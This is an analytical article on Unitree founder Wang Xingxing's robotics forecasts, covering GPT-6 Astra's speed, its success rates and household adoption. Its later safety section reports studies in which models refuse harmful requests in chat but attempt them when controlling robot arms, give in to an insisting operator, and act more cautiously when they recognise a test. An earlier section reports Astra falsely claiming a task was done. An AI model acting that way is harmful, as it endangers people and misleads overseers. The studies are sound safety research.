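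At the industry fair, Wang put more weight on data than he had in August 2025, saying that recordings from real robots were still crucial for getting through the last few centimetres and raising the success rate. If he is right, a general model trained mostly on text and images probably can't solve the problem alone. Its maker would have to obtain such recordings, or companies like Unitree would have to supply them.

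### The objection about speed

Astra is also slow. In one of the Galbot Team's tests, a simulated robot needed 250 decisions from the model for 30 seconds of walking, and each took almost 40 seconds on average, for a total of about two and three-quarter hours. The team paused the simulation while the model computed each decision, but a real robot would have fallen over. The programs in Si and colleagues' system reduce the number of decisions, but a tabletop task still took 12.7 minutes on average.

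People in the industry disagree about how much Astra's delay matters. 天南具身公园 (2026), in *王兴兴预言GPT-7将打穿具身，我们感受到焦虑在蔓延*, complains that some enthusiasts show off what Astra can do without mentioning how long it takes, while some sceptics dismiss it only because it is slow. The article argues that engineers can fix the delay with better deployment and smaller models, including models made by distillation, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large one. According to the article, contact with objects is the harder problem in the short term.

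Wang's answer at the fair was to divide the work: software for movement can run on the robot, while decisions and large deployments need computers in the cloud. The pairing of Astra with π0.5 follows a similar plan, but it still used 55% as many tokens (the units of text and images a model processes) as Astra did alone, because Astra had to review the proposed movements even though it changed few of them.

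### A loop in which AI improves the robot

Wang also expects faster progress because of what he calls self-evolution for physical AI, which he proposed in August. In October he said that robot developers still work in a primitive way. They have an idea, look up papers, write code, train and test a model, then feed the results into the next attempt by hand.

In his version, people set the rules and provide tools, and an AI agent does most of the rest. It searches for papers and open-source code, then writes a control program and runs it in simulation. If the program works there, the agent tries it on a real robot. AI and people score the result, and the agent uses the score to write the next version.

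Wang said this could speed up progress because the loop would improve whenever the underlying AI model did, it could use data from simulations, real robots and people, and robots could build up skills instead of starting again with each project. In October he said Unitree was gradually building the loop. People still had to judge whether a robot had done what they wanted, though he expected them to be less involved over time.

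Early experiments suggest that parts of the loop can work. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program for two simulated robot hands to play the piano and refine it through practice runs. In the Galbot Team's obstacle course test, Astra's simulated robot became steadier and got further over five attempts but never reached the end. In another of the team's tests, Astra reported that it had stood an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side. If an AI judging the results makes that mistake, the loop will reward bad programs, so Wang is right to keep people in it for now. Testing on physical robots also takes time, however quickly an agent writes code.

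### How far robots are from the 80/80 test

Even the best of these results falls short of Wang's definition of the ChatGPT moment. The 80/80 test requires at least 64% overall, and Astra with its own programs reached 51.6% on RoboDojo. Its job was also easier, because the robot stood at a table of known height, with cameras in known positions, and did not have to walk. It succeeded every time on three tasks and never on six others, one of which was putting a key in a lock and turning it.

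Simulated household work gives a closer comparison. The Galbot Team tested Astra on 15 tasks from RoboCasa365, in which a robot moves around simulated kitchens. With help from a dedicated model, Astra succeeded in 38.7% of trials.

Astra did no better on real robots. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra could reliably pick up objects and put them down, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it always failed some tasks that required exact movements. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own real-robot tests after Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment.

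Success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on the Galbot Team's simpler one-armed tasks, but in only 11.1% on a simulated set that Zhou and colleagues designed to require careful turning and alignment. Without an agreed list of tasks for the 80/80 test, a company could truthfully report either figure.

### Wang's interests and a rival's date

Wang's August forecast is evidence that he does not adjust his forecasts to suit Unitree's share price. It was his longest yet, and he gave it on the day after the listing, when investors were most excited. The shares fell that day, by 11% according to Baptista and colleagues and about 19% according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, though large swings are common after a Chinese listing. Unitree had already raised its money, so a cautious forecast was less harmful to the company than it would have been a week earlier,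 but it still did nothing to raise the value of Wang's own shares.

The October forecast looks more convenient for Unitree. By the time of the partner conference, the company was worth 212.6 billion yuan (about $30 billion), less than half its August peak, and Wang was addressing companies he wanted to build products for his robots. He told 央视财经 that a breakthrough might create demand for a million robots in its first year. If general models supply the robots' intelligence, 天南具身公园 expects robot makers to gain and companies that sell only robot software to suffer. According to 虎嗅网, Unitree's investors include DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that could supply such a model.

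There was a relevant development between the two forecasts, and other researchers measured it. Wang also credited an OpenAI model for his revised forecast, when he could have claimed a breakthrough of his own. The new fast case seems reasonable given the evidence. The cut in the slow case from ten years to five is harder to justify, because no experiment with Astra shows that the remaining problems will be solved by 2031.

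Wang He, the founder of Galbot, told Reuters in August that he expected the ChatGPT moment by 2028, when robots would do about 70 to 80% of everyday tasks without specialized training. His threshold is slightly lower than Wang Xingxing's, and he also sells robots. He was then the more optimistic of the two, but since October Wang Xingxing's fast-case forecast has been about as early as Wang He's.

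## Why he expects homes to come after factories and businesses

Wang expects factories and commercial services to adopt general-purpose robots before homes do. In August 2025 he gave ethics and safety as the reasons. In October 2026 he shortened his forecast for the ChatGPT moment to one or two years but still put homes last. He often describes that moment as a robot working in a stranger's home, but it could come before households adopt robots, because the 80/80 test only measures whether a robot can do the tasks. A household also needs the robot to be safe, reliable, reasonably fast and affordable.

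### What Wang has said about homes

In his People's Daily interview, translated by Geopolitechs, Wang said humanoids in every household were "still quite far off". He expected noticeable progress in the industry in three to five years, but thought ordinary households would take longer. He didn't say how much longer, or specify the ethical problems he mentioned. In February he had expected homes to follow shortly after the first commercial uses.

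He didn't think robots were ready for factories either, and told NetEase that sports and performances were an easier first use. A dance is easier than housework partly because the robot can learn every movement in advance. He compared robots at this stage to early computers, which were of little use to the public until developers wrote software for them.

At the industry fair on 12 October 2026, Wang said adoption would be faster in industry and business services than in homes, 澎湃新闻 reported. Unitree had been running pilots in car factories and other settings since 2024, but he said a full rollout would take some time. The robots' generalization and efficiency had to improve first, and he thought this "very likely" within the next few years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

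Wang gave no date for homes. IT之家 reported that in July he had said only that robots would eventually reach ordinary consumers. Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robot company Sharpa, spoke alongside him at the fair and mentioned robots entering large numbers of homes in ten years, though 胡 quotes this as a hypothetical.

### Why 80% is not enough for a household

In August 2026 Wang said he hoped to see a robot enter an unfamiliar household and complete about 80% of its tasks, according to Baptista and colleagues. An unfamiliar home is a good place to test generalization, but for the family living there, 80% would be a poor result. If people make $n$ requests a day and the robot completes each with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is

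$F = n(1 - p)$

If a family makes twenty requests a day and the robot succeeds at 80% of them, it will fail four times a day on average, or 28 times a week. If failures are independent, the family would have a day without any only about once in 87 days. To fail only once a week, the robot would have to succeed 99.3% of the time.

Most failures would be harmless, such as a sock left on the floor. But the robot would be working without professional supervision around children, pets, hot pans and stairs. 虎嗅网 points out that a chatbot can generate a new answer after a mistake, while a robot arm that moves to the wrong place may already have knocked something over.

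A factory can avoid much of this problem, since Wang says well-trained robots rarely fail in a fixed scene. The factory can train a robot for one job, keep the parts in the same place and fence the robot off from people. Such a robot could be useful without coming close to passing the 80/80 test. A home robot needs the general ability that the test measures, and also much higher reliability.

Speed is another obstacle. At the 12.7 minutes that GPT-6 Astra averaged on simulated tabletop tasks, twenty requests would take more than four hours.

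Factories can also spread a robot's price over more hours of work. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan (about $23,500) in 2025, according to the company's draft prospectus of May 2026. A robot that worked 16 hours a day for 300 days would cost about 35 yuan per hour in its first year, before electricity and repairs. If a family used it for an hour a day, it would cost about 456 yuan per hour. Even if the factory robot worked at half a person's speed, it would still be far cheaper per hour of useful work than the home robot.

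### Where Unitree's robots go now

Baptista and colleagues report from the prospectus that most of Unitree's customers are universities and research institutions. These customers can use a robot that doesn't work well yet, because they often buy it to improve it. The five largest customers accounted for only 12% of revenue in 2025.

The prospectus also names industrial customers that have tried Unitree's robots in practice, including State Grid, Sinopec, Amazon and BASF. It says the industry's commercial uses are mainly inspection by robot dogs, research with both robot dogs and humanoids, and consumer entertainment. An inspection robot walks a route and takes readings, so it seldom has to handle anything and relies mostly on movement skills, where Unitree is strongest.

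Humanoids in factories are at an earlier stage. Unitree has put robots on car production lines and in its own factories, but only as trials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* (2026). According to the prospectus, by the end of 2025 the company had not used its own general robot models in its products on a large scale and had done only limited data collection and testing in factories. That fits Wang's August 2026 remarks about inefficient assembly and retraining. Baptista and colleagues also describe humanoids as less efficient than human workers in most applications.

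Unitree's AI researchers are also testing robots in home settings and working on household chores. Neither China Daily nor Asia Business Daily gives a success rate for these trials, so it is unclear from their reports how close Unitree is to selling a useful home robot.

Business services fall between factories and homes. Sharpa has a robot making ice cream at a fixed station in a Dairy Queen shop in Shanghai, and 胡 reports that the company plans to deploy 30,000 robots in restaurants, shops and hotels. Xiang wants customers to be able to collect a small amount of data with Sharpa's tools, train the robot briefly and put it to work. A hotel chain could do this once for hundreds of similar rooms, whereas a family would have to do it for a single home.

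### Robots and dangerous commands

Wang named safety as a reason for delay before anyone had tested GPT-6 Astra on a robot, and later tests support him. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve published the first results of RoboHarm, which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous commands when they control a real robot arm. Astra attempted 97 of 100 commands, completed 60 and refused only two on safety grounds, according to 虎嗅网. The failed attempts are not very reassuring, because a more capable model would probably complete more of them.

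A larger version of the study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), shows that the problem isn't limited to Astra. It compared how the same models responded to the same tasks in text and through a robot. Six models refused 72% of the requests in text, but only 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the position of a real robot's grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

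Some models misidentified the objects in front of them. Others identified an object correctly but did not predict what would happen to it, and a few identified the danger and went ahead anyway. Better cameras would solve only part of this problem. In simulation, the models' refusal rate was 18% with a list of the objects and almost the same without one.

The study has only five tasks, each worded only one way, so its percentages may not apply to dangerous commands in general. The team adds that models sometimes recognize a test and behave more cautiously, so they could refuse even less often in ordinary use.

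Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, offers a likely explanation and an easy remedy. The software connecting Astra to his robot arm repeatedly prompted the model for the next movement towards the user's goal. It let the model give up if the goal was impossible, but never prompted it to judge whether the goal was acceptable. In 15 trials of household tasks that would have put a child or a pet at risk, Astra attempted all 15 and completed four. Grover then showed the model the opening camera images from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15, and accepted all 15 harmless instructions he used for comparison.

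A robot maker could add that question with one extra call to the model. However, Grover tried it only on recorded images, and a check at the start can't catch a danger that appears halfway through a task, such as a toddler walking into the kitchen.

Such dangers are common in homes because an ordinary request can be safe in one room and dangerous in another. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas argues that robots need the judgement to notice when something nearby makes a reasonable request dangerous. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this judgement with 11 laboratory and household tasks in which the scene made a harmless instruction dangerous. Six models chose the unsafe action 14% of the time when asked in chat and 47% when controlling a simulated arm. For the household tasks alone, the rate rose from 14% to 52%.

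The whole increase in the average came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while Astra and another OpenAI model stayed at or below 10% throughout. This matters for Unitree because DeepSeek, an investor in the company, has signed a memorandum with it that covers large AI models.

Astra's low rate in Alt's tests seems inconsistent with its 97 attempts in RoboHarm. The difference may be because Alt's robot could speak to its operator, which gave the model an obvious way to object. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the design of the software around a model matters a great deal, and companies can improve that design faster than they can improve the model itself.

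Alt also had the operator insist after a refusal. The models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as they did in chat, which is worrying because a robot may take orders from children.

Deliberate misuse is a separate danger, and probably part of what Wang meant by ethics. Lindahl (2025) describes tests in which researchers asked AI models to control robots in everyday settings, such as a kitchen or an older person's home. Some instructions involved physical harm, abuse or unlawful behaviour, and the researchers drew on FBI reports about stalking with hidden cameras and tracking devices. Every model failed, and the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Certification would take time to set up and could delay sales to households even after robots can do the work.

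### The case for homes sooner

Wang may be too cautious about homes. Consumers already buy Unitree's robots. In 2025 the online retailer JD.com was Unitree's second-largest customer, mainly for consumer robot dogs. The cheapest version of Unitree's Go2 robot dog costs less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). Its cheapest humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan (about $4,200), less than a third of what the base G1 cost in August 2025. If prices keep falling this quickly, cost may not hold back home use for long.

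People do not buy these machines to do housework, however. Wang told NetEase that robots about 1.2 metres tall, the height of the R1, were for developers and entertainment, and that heavy work was too much to expect of them. The prospectus lists Unitree's consumer markets as education, performances and services. It says that outside particular uses, consumers do not yet have a strong need for general-purpose robots, and that nobody has tested the robots' battery life, computing speed and durability on a large scale. Unitree was trying to sell shares, so it had little reason to understate its consumer market, although a prospectus has to warn investors about risks.

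The 2025 trials of π0.5 in real homes are better evidence that robots can do some housework. But the model's developers ran the trials and used simple instructions, so the results do not show how it would perform over months with a family.

A home robot also wouldn't have to pass the 80/80 test to sell. Robot vacuum cleaners became common because they do one job, cost little and can't do much damage when they fail. A slow, light robot that only picked up clothes and toys might succeed in the same way. Wang's order of adoption is more convincing for the robot he wants to build, a humanoid that accepts almost any request, because each new ability also gives it new ways to cause harm in a home.
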